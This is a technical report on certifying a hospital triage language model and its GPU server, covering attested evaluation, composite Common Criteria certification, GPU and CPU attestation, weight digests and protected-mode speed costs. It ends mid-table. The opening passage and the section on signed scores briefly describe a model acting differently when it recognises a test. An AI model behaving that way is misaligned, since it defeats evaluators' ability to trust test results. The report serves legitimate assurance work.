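Volkswagen's engineers wrote the switch deliberately, and investigators could look for it in the code. A language model may learn through training to behave differently in tests than in use, without anyone intending it, and nobody can find this simply by inspecting the weights. A hospital can run the equivalent of a road test by having doctors grade live answers that the certifier, not the supplier, has chosen at random. A hospital with 10,000 emergency patients a year would need to grade every answer for nearly four months to collect a sample of 3,000. Hospitals that use the same certified configuration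 should therefore pool their samples.

### Running the test inside protected hardware

Attested evaluation, the method used in Schnabl and colleagues' audit prototype, runs the test inside a trusted execution environment, which signs the result together with the model's digest. For the triage assistant, the signed record would also contain a nonce from the certifier and digests of the tokenizer and the patient cases.

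The certifier may not own a server with eight B200s, and this method would let it use the supplier's machine without trusting the supplier to report the result honestly. The patient cases must be kept secret from the supplier, which could otherwise train the model on them. The weights are open, so they don't need to be kept secret.

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version built on a protected Intel CPU. Each kind of statement, such as a model's accuracy or the origin of a single answer, has its own small measuring program. The verifier checks the signature and whether that program is authorised to produce that kind of statement. The extra work added at most 0.35% to the time of an accuracy test. However, the largest model tested had 14.7 million parameters, and the triage assistant has nearly 5,000 times as many.

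Signing each answer separately added much more time, between 39% and 3,955%. The hardware needed roughly 25 milliseconds to sign, while the smallest model took less than one millisecond to load its input and answer. Duddu and colleagues suggest having the hardware certify an ordinary signing key once, then using that key to sign each answer. They list the remaining overhead as 0.17% to 1.17%, but the times in the same table give 17% to 117%. Most of that overhead comes from recomputing the model's digest for every answer, which a server could avoid by keeping the measured model in protected memory.

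*PAL\*M* (2026) extends the approach to language models with up to 8 billion parameters, on a protected Intel CPU and one NVIDIA H100. Its evaluation tests took between 0.13% and 11.24% longer than the same tests without the measurements. The slowdown was greatest when the system read questions one at a time from disk. An operator could swap a question after the initial check, so the system measures each question, along with its position in the list, at the moment of use.

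This takes about 2.3 milliseconds per question, which is noticeable when the model needs only 40 milliseconds to answer a multiple-choice question. It would add about six seconds over 2,425 triage cases. Computing the digest of a 15-gigabyte model took about 27 seconds, so the hospital's 70 gigabytes would take roughly two minutes. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, the protected environment adds under 7% overhead for an 8-billion-parameter model and almost none at 70 billion.

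Secrecy on both sides is harder to arrange. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested Google's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on secret prompts that no model had processed before. Both Google and the evaluator, a non-profit called AVERI, had to approve the code before it ran. If one side hid part of its code, the software was supposed to confirm that the hidden part used only approved functions that cannot send data out. Google could not fully meet this condition because removing its proprietary code would have taken too much engineering, and AVERI accepted the exception. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, so Google was partly vouching for its own test. Trask and colleagues published no scores. They found that the main obstacle was legal agreements and code review rather than computing.

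All of these experiments used a CPU or a single GPU, so an attested test on the hospital's eight-GPU server would go beyond them.

### What a signed score does not show

Duddu and colleagues stress that attestation guarantees which computation ran, not that the computation was correct. The hardware would put a valid signature on a perfect score even if the certifier had chosen 50 easy cases, or if the model had behaved well only because it recognised the test.

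A signed score also doesn't show how many other scores the supplier discarded. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that one leading AI company privately tested 27 versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best. Each of the 27 results could have carried a valid signature. The certifier could require the supplier to register each test before it starts and log every outcome, including runs that stop early.

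Human grading usually happens outside the protected environment. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI's staff graded the answers, so a signature from the hardware could cover them but not the grades. The hospital's doctors could cover their grades too by signing them together with a cryptographic hash of the answers they read.

Schnabl and colleagues also designed a signed record showing that a compressed model came from a particular full-size one. They suggested that a supplier could then audit the compressed copy and deploy the original, presenting the audit as a valid approximation. But the record proves only where the copy came from, and given Kadadekar's results on compression, one version's score is weak evidence about the other.

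## Joining a hardware evaluation to a model evaluation

An attested test can prove that the triage assistant earned its score on a genuine GPU in protected mode, but it gives no evidence that the protection would withstand an attack. Judging medical advice and testing a chip's defences take different expertise, so one certifier probably can't do both. The smart-card industry has long had a similar split, in which one firm makes the chip in a bank card, another writes the software, and a single certificate covers the combined product. This method, called composite evaluation, is the closest working precedent for certifying a model together with its hardware.

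### Who receives which document

*Composite product evaluation for smart cards and similar devices for CC3.1* (2024), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, explains that many software makers can build on a single evaluation of a chip. If ten suppliers each wanted to certify a medical assistant on the same three GPU models, reusing the results would cut the number of GPU evaluations from thirty to three.

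The current rules for composite evaluation are in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024), one of the documents that European certification authorities use alongside Common Criteria. The chip is the "base component" and the software is the "dependent component". The method is mainly used for smart cards, but could in principle apply to any secure product with an independently evaluated part. ECSO (2022), a European cybersecurity industry group, argued that cloud systems and cars had become so complex that certifiers could only deal with them by assembling certified components. In December 2025, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) added an EU version of the rules for smart cards and similar devices to EUCC, the EU's Common Criteria scheme.

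Besides the chip maker and the software developer, the process involves an integrator, who puts the software on the chip, a sponsor, who commissions the evaluation, a laboratory and a certification body. In the hospital example, NVIDIA would be the chip maker and the assistant's supplier would be the software developer. Each party receives only what it needs:

| Document | What it contains | Who receives it |
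|---|---|---|
| Chip's certification report | The chip certifier's conclusions | All five other parties |
| Chip's user guidance | How to use the chip securely | Integrator, software developer, laboratory, certification body |
| Chip's security target | The chip's security requirements and assumptions | Software developer, laboratory, certification body |
| Evaluation report for composite use | The attacks that the chip's laboratory tried, and their results | Laboratory, certification body |
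| Evidence about the combined product | Compliance with the guidance, the installed versions and the delivery procedures | Laboratory, certification body |

The laboratory may also ask for special test samples of a smart-card chip.

The evaluation report for composite use is the most sensitive document. It is a shortened version of the chip laboratory's full report, but the Common Criteria standard requires it to include enough detail for the second laboratory to reproduce attacks that the software must help prevent. The software developer never sees this report, so the chip laboratory must make sure that all its recommendations on secure use also appear in the user guidance, which the developer receives.

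The chip maker decides whether to release the report, and only marked copies go out. But *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) requires the laboratory and certification body that examined the chip to share the relevant information with those examining the composite product. An equivalent rule for AI hardware would stop a GPU maker from favouring some model suppliers by withholding its report from the others.

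### Five checks on the finished product

With these documents, the second laboratory makes five checks. For the triage assistant they might look like this:

1. The laboratory compares the two security targets. If the GPU's target assumes a locked server room, the assistant's target can't promise protection in an open corridor.
2. It checks that the integrator received genuine parts and installed the evaluated versions with the right settings.
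3. It checks that the software follows the GPU's guidance. If the developer has ignored a requirement, the developer must show that the product is still secure.
4. It tests whether the security functions of the finished product work.
5. It attacks the finished product, using the GPU report to concentrate on the places where software and hardware meet.

Each check ends in a pass, a fail or an inconclusive result. The certificate then covers the whole product, because the laboratory has examined the software and the chip together.

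### Why the chip needs at least the same assurance

A composite certificate gives one assurance level for the whole product. The rules assume that the chip's own level is at least as high, and any exception needs discussion within the certification scheme. Suppose one laboratory tested the GPU against a hobbyist with cheap tools, and another tested the assistant's software against a foreign intelligence service. A certificate at the higher level would imply that the whole server could resist the intelligence service, but the service would attack the GPU, which had been tested only against the hobbyist.

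EU rules could limit how strong a joint certificate can be. EUCC grades the search for weaknesses from 1 to 5, and its "high" certificates start at grade 3. Grades 4 and 5 are normally available only to products covered by certain listed protection profiles or belonging to one of two technical domains: "smart cards and similar devices" and "hardware devices with security boxes", such as payment terminals. A national authority can approve exceptions. Unless the authorities accepted a GPU as a "similar device", it would probably stop at grade 3, and so would an assistant certified with it.

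### The 18-month limit

An EUCC certificate for a chip can last five years, but laboratories can reuse the chip's evaluation report for at most 18 months, because attack methods improve and old attack tests gradually lose their value. The second laboratory must submit the full results of its own attack tests to the certification body within those 18 months, though the resulting certificate may come later.

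Suppose a laboratory issues a report on the hospital's B200 GPUs on 1 January 2027. The laboratory that evaluates the triage assistant has to submit its results by 1 July 2028. If it is late, the certification body will generally ask for a re-assessment of the GPU, either through new attack tests or a statement from the GPU's certifier that the old results still hold.

Composite products can also be built on one another, and then the oldest report sets the deadline. Suppose a company has its inference engine evaluated on the B200, and the report on that combination is dated 1 October 2027. That report alone would be usable until 1 April 2029, but the deadline for the assistant is still 1 July 2028, because the engine's evaluation relies on the GPU report from January 2027. Nine of the GPU report's 18 months have already passed by the date of the engine report.

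A new kind of attack can shorten the period. If researchers found a much better way to attack GPUs in March 2028, the certification body could demand a re-assessment focused on that attack, even though the report would be only 14 months old.

The limit applies to new evaluations and doesn't end existing certificates. If the certifier issued the assistant's certificate in September 2028 for the full five years, the certificate would run until September 2033, when the GPU's attack tests would be more than six and a half years old. A joint certificate should therefore require new attack tests on the hardware during its term.

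### Who assesses a changed chip

If the chip changes, the body that certified the chip assesses the change first. The body that certified the composite product then uses that assessment to judge the whole product. If only the software changes, the body that certified the composite product decides alone.

For the hospital, this division of work would make sense for security, but it wouldn't be enough to catch changes in the assistant's answers. The EU's 2025 amendment defines a change as minor if it doesn't adversely affect the assurance in the certificate. Suppose NVIDIA changed the order in which its software adds numbers. The GPU's certifier could correctly call this minor, because the memory protection would be as strong as before. But some patients near the border between two urgency levels might get a different result. The joint certifier would need to know about every change to the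 GPU's software, including those the GPU's certifier considers minor.

### The "composed" alternative

Common Criteria also has a method called "composed" evaluation, which is easily confused with composite evaluation. It takes two parts that laboratories have already evaluated separately and examines how they interact. It gives a level on a separate scale, which the Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation for Smart Cards and similar devices* (2018) describes as not comparable with the usual levels.

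The composed route also covers only attackers with up to "enhanced-basic" ability, the second of four levels (basic, enhanced-basic, moderate and high). Bank cards and signature cards have to resist stronger attackers, so their makers use composite evaluation, which has no such limit.

The difference in strength may not matter much for the hospital, since enhanced-basic corresponds to grade 3 on the EU's scale, and a GPU would probably not get a higher grade anyway. The bigger problem is that the composed route needs a separate evaluation of the assistant without its hardware. The engine and the chips can change the answers, so that evaluation would be weak evidence of what the nurse will see.

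### Guidance that a model can't follow

Card software gets much of its security from following the chip's guidance. Each requirement in that guidance has to state clearly what the developer must do and which attack this prevents. For example, the guidance might require the developer to check a PIN twice, in case an attacker disturbs the chip during the first check. A laboratory can then look for the second check in the code.

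Guidance for the B200 might require protected mode on all eight GPUs and a minimum firmware version. The inference engine can meet requirements like these, and the technicians who set up the server can follow them, but nobody could point to which of the model's seventy billion weights satisfy them. Composite evaluation would therefore fit best if the engine, driver and settings counted as the dependent component, with the weights as data that they load. The certifier would test the model's medical behaviour separately.

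NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* resembles the evidence an integrator would have to supply. It lists the layers of a server, the settings in use and who holds the evidence for each. The worked example is a Dell server with eight RTX Pro 6000 GPUs, but each protected environment gets only one GPU, and the triage model needs all eight.

### A much larger chip

Makers of security chips try to keep the hardware, software and communication protocols simple, because a small set of functions is easier to audit. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) lists little more than creating and storing keys, signing documents and checking signatures. The makers also share a protection profile. Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales sponsored its latest version, which Eurosmart announced in *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (2026).

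A B200 has 208 billion transistors, and NVIDIA doesn't document exactly how its tensor cores round. No laboratory could examine the whole GPU as closely as a smart card chip. The EU's 2025 list of recommended protection profiles includes one for trusted execution environments but none for GPUs.

Under Common Criteria, the software in a composite product may not rely on chip functions that the chip's evaluation left out. If a laboratory evaluated only the parts of the GPU that start the chip, hold its keys and isolate its memory, it would leave out the tensor cores, which the triage model uses for every answer. The certifier could use that evaluation to support a claim about the secrecy of patients' data, but not one about the model's answers.

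The server's layout also makes composite evaluation difficult, because the method assumes that one part sits on top of another and that the lower part doesn't depend on the upper one. Common Criteria also describes components that work side by side, but provides no specific method for combining their assurance. The hospital's eight GPUs exchange partial results with each other and data with the CPU, so they are closer to the side-by-side arrangement. A laboratory could more simply evaluate the whole server as one base component, but each new server design would then need its own evaluation.

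### Secrecy and correct answers

A smart-card evaluation mainly tests whether an attacker can steal or change something. The triage assistant's hardware also affects whether a patient with chest pain sees a doctor in time. A GPU could pass the hardest attack tests and still round numbers differently from the GPU the doctors tested the model on. The rule that the chip's assurance must equal or exceed the product's has no counterpart for the triage assistant, because no level of security assurance sets a limit on medical errors.

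The hardware report could include a second part on arithmetic. It would list the GPU libraries the laboratory tested and show whether results changed with batch size or between two GPUs of the same type. This would help the certifier choose which configurations to test, though it couldn't replace the equivalence test on patient cases.

The two parts would also go out of date for different reasons. The security results need something like the 18-month limit because attackers learn new methods. Rounding doesn't change over time, so the arithmetic results could remain usable until someone changes the GPU, its firmware or its software.

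### What about 80 evaluations missed

In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security laboratory NinjaLab disclosed a flaw in the cryptographic library that Infineon supplies with its security chips. An attacker with specialised equipment and a few minutes of physical access to a device could obtain a secret signing key. The affected products included YubiKeys, small devices that people use to log in to online accounts.

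Roche estimated that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years. Between 2010 and 2024, the chips and the vulnerable code went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the two highest grades for resistance to attack. Certifiers also approved just under 30 updates to existing certificates in that time.

The 18-month limit would not have exposed the flaw, because repeated evaluations missed it too. Smart-card laboratories have to take the same shared documents on attack methods into account, so the 80 evaluations probably amounted to far fewer than 80 independent searches. A laboratory that evaluates a card also reuses the chip's evaluation report, so anything the chip's laboratory missed is likely to go unnoticed in every card built on that chip.

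The disclosure process began on 19 April 2024, and Infineon confirmed on 26 July that it had written and tested a fix. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, then issued three new certificates for Infineon security chips with updated software, while its analysis of other products continued. Some products could receive an update, but owners of others might have to manage the risk another way. An earlier flaw in Infineon's software had affected Estonian identity cards.

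Under EUCC, the holder of a chip's certificate must now tell the holders of dependent certificates about a potential vulnerability. A joint certifier would need GPU makers to have the same duty, and would need a record of which certificates rely on which hardware report. Otherwise it could not quickly identify the hospitals affected by a newly discovered flaw.

Evaluation is useful despite the flaw. Roche advised people to keep using the affected login devices, because they still protect against fake websites and the attack requires physical access to the device. But if laboratories could miss a flaw for 14 years in chips that their makers deliberately keep simple, they could also miss one in a B200, so its certificate should state which attacks the laboratory tried and not imply that no others exist.

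### Reviews of data-centre chips

Data-centre operators and hardware makers already have a lighter kind of independent review. The Open Compute Project, a non-profit that develops shared designs for data-centre equipment, launched its Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement programme, or S.A.F.E., in October 2023. According to its *OCP S.A.F.E. Program*, the programme covers the firmware of devices such as CPUs, GPUs, network controllers and storage. The manufacturer chooses a reviewer from an approved list and gives it access to confidential material.

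Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe the process from the viewpoint of NCC Group, one of the approved reviewers. The reviewer first works out which attacks the device might face. The review can then have up to three scopes, each building on the one before:

- Scope 1 looks for flaws that could let an attacker take over a component.
- Scope 2 examines how components interact and which of them trust each other.
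- Scope 3 covers resistance to physical attacks, and may include hands-on testing.

In one device, the reviewers found unclear boundaries between the main system and a new trusted execution environment, which could have let an attacker use one to attack the other. This kind of source-code review might find faults that attack tests on a finished chip would miss.

A S.A.F.E. review has no pass or fail result. The reviewer gives the manufacturer a detailed report, the manufacturer fixes what it chooses, and the reviewer can test again. The manufacturer can choose whether to publish the short version of the report, but must publish it to claim the programme's endorsement. That version may list unresolved problems. The Open Compute Project nevertheless calls a listed device "approved", so a hospital should read the report rather than rely on the label.

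Published reviews include NCC Group's audit of the firmware for Caliptra, an open-source security block that chip makers can build into larger processors. AMI, which makes server firmware, says two of its products completed reviews in 2024. Each review applies to one combination of product and firmware, and a new release needs a follow-up review of the changes. The certifier would therefore need to look for a report on the exact firmware versions in the hospital's list.

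Even a very good S.A.F.E. report couldn't serve as the base for a composite certificate, because the rules require a valid certificate for the chip. A joint certifier could still use the report as supporting evidence. The certifier could require a Scope 3 review of the GPU's firmware, refuse any release with a serious unresolved flaw, and add the digests of the reviewed releases to the reference values that the hospital's verifier checks.

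## Producing proof that the certified combination is running

Once the certification body has tested the triage assistant and published reference values for every file and chip on the hospital's list, the server has to produce evidence that a verifier can compare with those values. IETF's *RFC 9334* calls the server the attester. The GPUs, the CPU and the software that loads the weights each have to contribute evidence, because none of them can measure the whole system.

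### How a GPU enters protected mode

NVIDIA publishes little about what happens inside its chips at start-up. Gu, Valdez and colleagues, from IBM and Ohio State University, reconstructed the process for the H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). They added logging to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver, intercepted calls from the closed parts and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. The hospital's B200s belong to the next generation, in which NVIDIA seems to have moved some of the work to a different internal processor, but the start-up process is probably similar overall.

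A technician switches on protected mode, and the GPU applies the setting at its next reset. A small security processor inside the GPU starts first and checks the signature on its own firmware. On some boards, a separate chip also checks that firmware. The driver, running on the CPU, then sends the firmware for the GPU's control processor. The security processor checks NVIDIA's signature on the first part of this firmware, which then checks and loads the rest.

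Next, the driver and the control processor agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it, each for one kind of traffic between CPU and GPU. The GPU also blocks most access from the rest of the server. To test this, Gu and colleagues tried to read about 4.2 million positions in the H100's control registers, which hold its settings and status. The share of positions that returned a value fell from 7.94% with protected mode off to 0.02%, or 1,042 positions, with it on. No public document explains what those 1,042 positions do, and the researchers asked NVIDIA to say why they need to stay readable.

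An old release with a known flaw may also carry a valid signature, so the verifier still has to find out which release is running.

### Five certificates and 64 measurements

At start-up, each GPU combines the secret key that NVIDIA burned into it during manufacture with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, with which it signs its reports. The verifier can trace the attestation key back to NVIDIA through five digital certificates:

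| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Its place in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | GPU | Contains the public key for checking the report; signed with the GPU's built-in key |
| Device identity | GPU | Identifies this one GPU as genuine |
| Provisioner | Driver | Belongs to the NVIDIA authority that signed the device's certificate |
| Model | Driver | Links the provisioner to the root |
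| Root | The verifier's own copy | NVIDIA's top-level certificate |

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier replaces it with its own copy. Otherwise, someone who had tampered with the driver could supply a false root and build a false chain on it.

The verifier then works through these steps:

1. It checks the signatures in the chain and asks an NVIDIA online service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
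2. It collects the GPU's report and checks the signature. The report contains a nonce that the verifier sent, and 64 records, each with a digest of something like a piece of firmware or a configuration setting.
3. It reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and downloads the matching lists of approved measurements from NVIDIA. NVIDIA signs these lists too, so the verifier checks their certificates.
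4. It compares the measurements in the report with the approved ones. A single mismatch means that the GPU isn't in the expected state.

If everything matches, the software on the server can switch the GPU to its "ready" state. The hospital's verifier also has to apply the certification body's own, shorter list of tested releases.

Gu and colleagues ran their experiments on one GPU of an eight-GPU server because their system couldn't yet protect several at once. NVIDIA later added a multi-GPU mode for the H100, but left the traffic between the GPUs unencrypted for speed. The hospital's B200s encrypt this traffic.

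### Why the CPU needs its own report

The GPU's report doesn't cover the inference engine, tokenizer, system prompt or filters, which all run on the CPU. In a protected server, they run inside a confidential virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software, with memory that the CPU encrypts.

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a virtual machine proves its state on an Intel processor. The machine requests a report from a protected Intel module containing the measurements taken at start-up. It passes the report to a separate signing program on the same server, which signs it with a key backed by Intel's certificates. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with its reference values.

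NVIDIA's protected mode works only with a protected CPU. The virtual machine holds the nurse's text and the weights before they reach the GPUs, and it has full authority to configure the GPUs. According to Gu and colleagues, anyone who takes over the virtual machine effectively defeats the GPU's protection too.

The software that checks the GPU's report can also run inside the virtual machine. A technician could edit it to accept any GPU, and only the CPU's measurements would reveal the change. The CPU's report alone would not be enough either, because the connection to the GPUs runs through parts of the server that the hospital's administrators control.

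Checking both reports takes little time. Schambach and colleagues measured an average of 1.16 seconds over 100 runs for one Intel processor and one H200 GPU. The verifier ran on the same server, so this figure excludes network delays. They also skipped part of the verification, because the Intel processor was a pre-production model and the verifier didn't recognise all of the H200's measurements. Even if each of the hospital's GPUs took the full 1.16 seconds, checking eight in a row would take less than ten seconds.

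### Three layers of evidence

The MITRE draft by Spina and colleagues sorts the evidence into three layers:

| Layer | What the verifier wants to know | Evidence from the triage server | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Is this a genuine protected machine with acceptable firmware? | One CPU report and eight GPU reports | Pass, fail |
| Image | Is the loaded software exactly what was approved? | Digests of the operating system, engine and prompt files; a check on the weights | Pass, fail |
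| Runtime | Has anything changed since start-up? | Checks on the operating system's core, new programs and network connections | Pass, alert, fail |

A failure in any layer ends trust in the whole server. The alert verdict lets an operator record unusual behaviour without shutting the service down, for example while learning which network connections the engine normally makes.

The platform layer is the most mature, but MITRE's web page for its *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* describes attestation during operation as still "largely undefined".

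The draft also divides control of the reference values between two parties. The platform's vendor sets the values for the operating system and the monitoring tools, and a customer can't override them, so an administrator with a valid password can't approve a modified operating system. A joint certificate should have a similar division, in which only the certification body can change the reference values for the weights, engine and filters, while the hospital's technicians manage unrelated software such as the page that shows waiting times.

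### Identifying the model

Even a perfect platform report doesn't prove which weights the server has loaded. Sokolov tested a way to include the model in the signed evidence, using a software emulation of a security chip. One of the chip's registers held a digest representing the model. The verifier accepted a fresh report with the right digest, flagged a report in which Sokolov had replaced the digest, and rejected an old report sent in reply to a new nonce. It also detected a false record of the model's output attached to a genuine report. The experiment used an emulated chip and no real model file, so it tested the protocol's logic but not the hardware or the handling of large files.

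For a real model, a loading program inside the server's virtual machine can compute the digest of each weight file as it loads the file, and add the digest to the evidence that the CPU signs. Alternatively, the program's settings can list the approved digests, and the program loads only files that match them. The CPU's report then identifies the model indirectly, because it includes a measurement of the settings, which changes if anyone edits the approved digests.

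The disk is outside the protected area, so the program has to compute the digest from the same copy in protected memory that it sends to the GPUs. If it read the file twice, an administrator could supply the approved file for the measurement and a different one for loading.

The reference digests have to come from someone the verifier trusts. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) recommends that a model's producer sign claims about its files, and that users first decide whether they trust the signer. For the triage assistant, the developer's signature would cover the original weights. Whoever compressed them to 8 bits would have to sign the smaller files, and the certification body would sign a statement that it had tested those smaller files.

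The other method is to encrypt the weights and release the key only to an approved machine. Spina and colleagues chose this for large files. The server sends its evidence to a key service, receives the key and decrypts the weights in a way that detects any alteration. This is equivalent to computing a digest, as the draft describes it, only if the right party holds the key. A successful decryption shows that someone with the key produced the file. If the hospital's technicians had the key, they could encrypt a different model with it, and the server would load that model without an error.

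The certification body could solve this by encrypting the approved files and keeping the key away from the hospital. The loading program would also have to refuse unencrypted files, since anyone can download the triage model's weights. For an open-weight model, measuring the files at load is simpler, and the digests can be compared directly with the public files. Key release makes more sense for a proprietary model, whose developer wants to encrypt the weights anyway.

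### Is computing a digest too slow?

According to the MITRE draft, digests delay start-up too much. The table checks this claim with rough numbers for the hospital's 70 gigabytes, assuming a drive that reads 2 gigabytes per second. The digest speed comes from the *PAL\*M* experiment, and the decryption and copying speeds come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

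| Step | Speed | Time for 70 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Reading from the drive | 2 GB/s | 35 seconds |
| Computing digests, one file at a time | 0.56 GB/s | about 2 minutes |
| Computing digests, eight files at a time | 4.4 GB/s | 16 seconds |
| Decrypting on one processor core | 13.9 GB/s | 5 seconds |
| Copying to eight GPUs in protected mode | 10 GB/s for each GPU | about 1 second |

The server has to read the weights from the drive in any case, which takes 35 seconds. It can compute the digests while it reads. With eight processor cores working in parallel, the drive would still be the slowest part, so measuring the weights would add almost nothing to the start-up time. A loader that handles one file at a time would add about a minute and a half.

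Either delay is acceptable for a hospital server that restarts once a month. It could be a problem for a cloud provider that starts extra copies of a model whenever demand rises, but only if the provider can't spread the work over several cores.

The draft's alternative may not save much work either. The machine would record a digest of the encrypted weights as evidence, but the draft doesn't specify how to obtain that digest. If the machine has to compute an ordinary SHA-256 digest of the encrypted files, it does the same work the alternative was meant to avoid. The alternative saves work only if the machine records the short authentication code that decryption checks anyway.

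### Tying the evidence to the connection

The verifier's nonce rules out old reports, but on a server with several chips the reports also have to belong together. Spina and colleagues suggest deriving the GPUs' nonce from the same inputs as the CPU's. The verifier can recompute both nonces, so it would notice a fresh CPU report paired with an old GPU report.

A fresh report may still come from the wrong machine. Suppose someone connects a cheap computer with a 4-bit copy of the model to the hospital's network and labels it as the triage server. When the patient-record system sends a nonce, the cheap computer forwards it to the certified server and passes back the genuine reply. The signatures are valid and the nonce is new, but the nurse's questions go to the uncertified model.

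The remedy is to include the server's connection key in the evidence. When two computers open an encrypted connection over TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, the server presents a public key and proves that it holds the matching private key. The certified server generates both keys inside its protected memory and puts a digest of the public key into the report that the CPU signs. The patient-record system checks that digest against the public key presented on its connection. The cheap computer can forward the report, but without the private key it has to present a different public key, which doesn't match the digest.

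This check works only if the encrypted connection runs all the way to the protected machine. Many organisations put a device in front of their servers that decrypts incoming traffic, inspects it and distributes it. The patient-record system would then receive that device's key instead of the server's. Spina and colleagues recommend devices that pass the encrypted traffic through without decrypting it. If the hospital needs to inspect the traffic, the patient-record system and the server can set up a second encrypted channel inside the first. The hospital could also attest the device, but it would then have to trust the device to handle the traffic properly.

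Shortcuts in TLS can also weaken the check. A client that reconnects may resume an earlier session without asking for new evidence. One option also lets it send data before the new connection is complete, and an attacker can record that early data and send it again, possibly to another server in the same group. The draft requires servers to reject early data when they must provide evidence, and it suggests limiting how long clients can resume old sessions.

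### TRACE and the Weight Custody Manifest

A hospital that buys servers and verifiers from different companies needs a common format for this evidence. The company OPAQUE introduced two open formats in 2026. TRACE records what ran, and the Weight Custody Manifest sets conditions for decrypting a model.

PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* (2026), the project's page in a public index of Python software, describes a single signed record for an AI agent's work. It contains:

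- the model's name, version and weights digest
- the type of protected machine and its measurement
- a digest of the rules that the agent had to follow
- the sensitivity of the data
- a digest of the agent's calls to other tools, and how many there were
- the verifier's result, and a link to a public log.

Most of these fields would suit the triage assistant, with its system prompt and filters recorded as its rules. However, the sample record lists one machine type and one measurement, while the hospital's server produces nine reports. The first version supports Intel and AMD processors and NVIDIA's H100. General support for protected GPUs is planned for the next version.

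The digest in the model field is only as reliable as the software that fills it in. The sample record contains a weights digest for one of Anthropic's Claude models and a measurement from an AMD processor. Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so an agent that uses Claude over the internet couldn't compute this digest itself. The sample seems to be an illustration, since its timestamp is from June 2025 and its log entry is from June 2026. A certification body that accepted TRACE records would need its own rule requiring protected software to measure the weights on the machine that loads them.

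OPAQUE developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. NVIDIA is not among the named developers. In August 2026 OPAQUE handed the format to the Linux Foundation (2026), which promised governance independent of any vendor and reported nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks. Automated systems account for many downloads of Python packages, so the count is a poor measure of how many organisations use TRACE. The announcement also said that the Coalition for Secure AI would host the technical work, but according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), the foundation and OPAQUE later removed that claim from their statements.

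Under the Weight Custody Manifest, OPAQUE's key broker releases a model's decryption key only to a machine that meets the builder's signed conditions. The machine's evidence combines the broker's challenge, a measurement of the running software and a key for the connection, so the broker can encrypt the decryption key for that one launch. OPAQUE published the manifest format as a preview for developers, and Help Net Security mentions no other company behind it.

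In the public demonstration, the broker and the model's software run as one ordinary Python program with a placeholder key. OPAQUE reported that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files, but this is evidence only of the software's consistency. Anyone relying on the manifest must repeat the test on the machines they plan to use.

### What protection costs in speed

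Once the weights are in the GPUs' memory and the patient-record system has accepted the evidence, the nurse can ask the first question. Protected mode hardly slows the arithmetic, but it slows communication between the chips by an amount that depends heavily on the software. Confidential.ai, the company behind the Blackwell benchmark, ran the same models on one server with eight B200s, with protection on and off. Protection reduced the server's speed by about 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with some standard versions.

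Part of the loss comes from the commands the CPU sends to the GPU, which each take about 12 microseconds longer in protected mode. In one test, the vLLM engine sent about 185 commands for every round of tokens, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a round of 4.5 milliseconds. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by recording the commands as one sequence that the GPU replays. The standard version of another engine, SGLang, lost 34–39% because protected mode made it wait for each token to reach the CPU before starting the next round. A patch that moves this copying into the background reduced the loss on a single GPU to below 1%.

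Encrypting the traffic between GPUs costs speed that better software can't fully recover. Most of this cost arises while the model reads the question, so it matters less when the answer is long. The company measured the effect on a model with 229 billion parameters, spread over all eight GPUs and answering 32 requests at once:

| Length of each answer | Speed lost in protected mode |
|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 14.4% |
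| 512 tokens | 10.1% |
| 1,024 tokens | 7.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 1.1% |

These are single runs, which can vary by about two percentage points. Repeated runs at 2,048 tokens gave a loss of about 3%.

The hospital's answers are around 200 tokens long, so it should expect a loss closer to 14% than to the advertised 1–3%. The nurse would barely notice, since a 256-token answer in this test took about 5.6 seconds instead of 4.8.

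The supplier could avoid the encrypted traffic between GPUs by running a full copy of the triage model on each one. A B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the whole model would fit, and the server could run eight copies. In the benchmark, a compressed 72-billion-parameter model on a single B200 lost almost no speed in most tests. But the certification body would have to test this arrangement as a separate configuration.

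Older hardware and software can be much slower. Schambach and colleagues measured losses of 35–63% on a single H200 with 128-token answers, and the loss shrank as the GPU handled more requests at once. The short answers and the serving software probably explain much of the difference from the B200 results.

Protected mode could also affect the triage assistant's answers. SGLang chooses between several routines for multiplying matrices by timing them, but protected mode restricts the GPU's timers so that attackers can't use them to learn secrets. Some timings come out negative, so SGLang may choose a different routine than it would on an unprotected server, and that routine may round differently. Confidential.ai's patch switches to another timer. The certifier should therefore test the assistant with protected mode on and with exactly the patches that the hospital will use.

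## Checking that proof and knowing what it leaves open

The hospital's verifier has to check the triage server's nine signed reports before the patient-record system releases any data, and the hospital has to decide in advance what to do if a check fails. Even if every check passes, some doubts remain, and settling them takes other methods, such as visiting the server room or repeating some of the model's calculations elsewhere.

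### Five checks and what a failure means

The order of the checks matters. A report that looks fresh can't be trusted if its signature is forged, and correct measurements from last month don't establish the server's current state.

| Check | What the verifier looks for | What a failure means | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|---|---|
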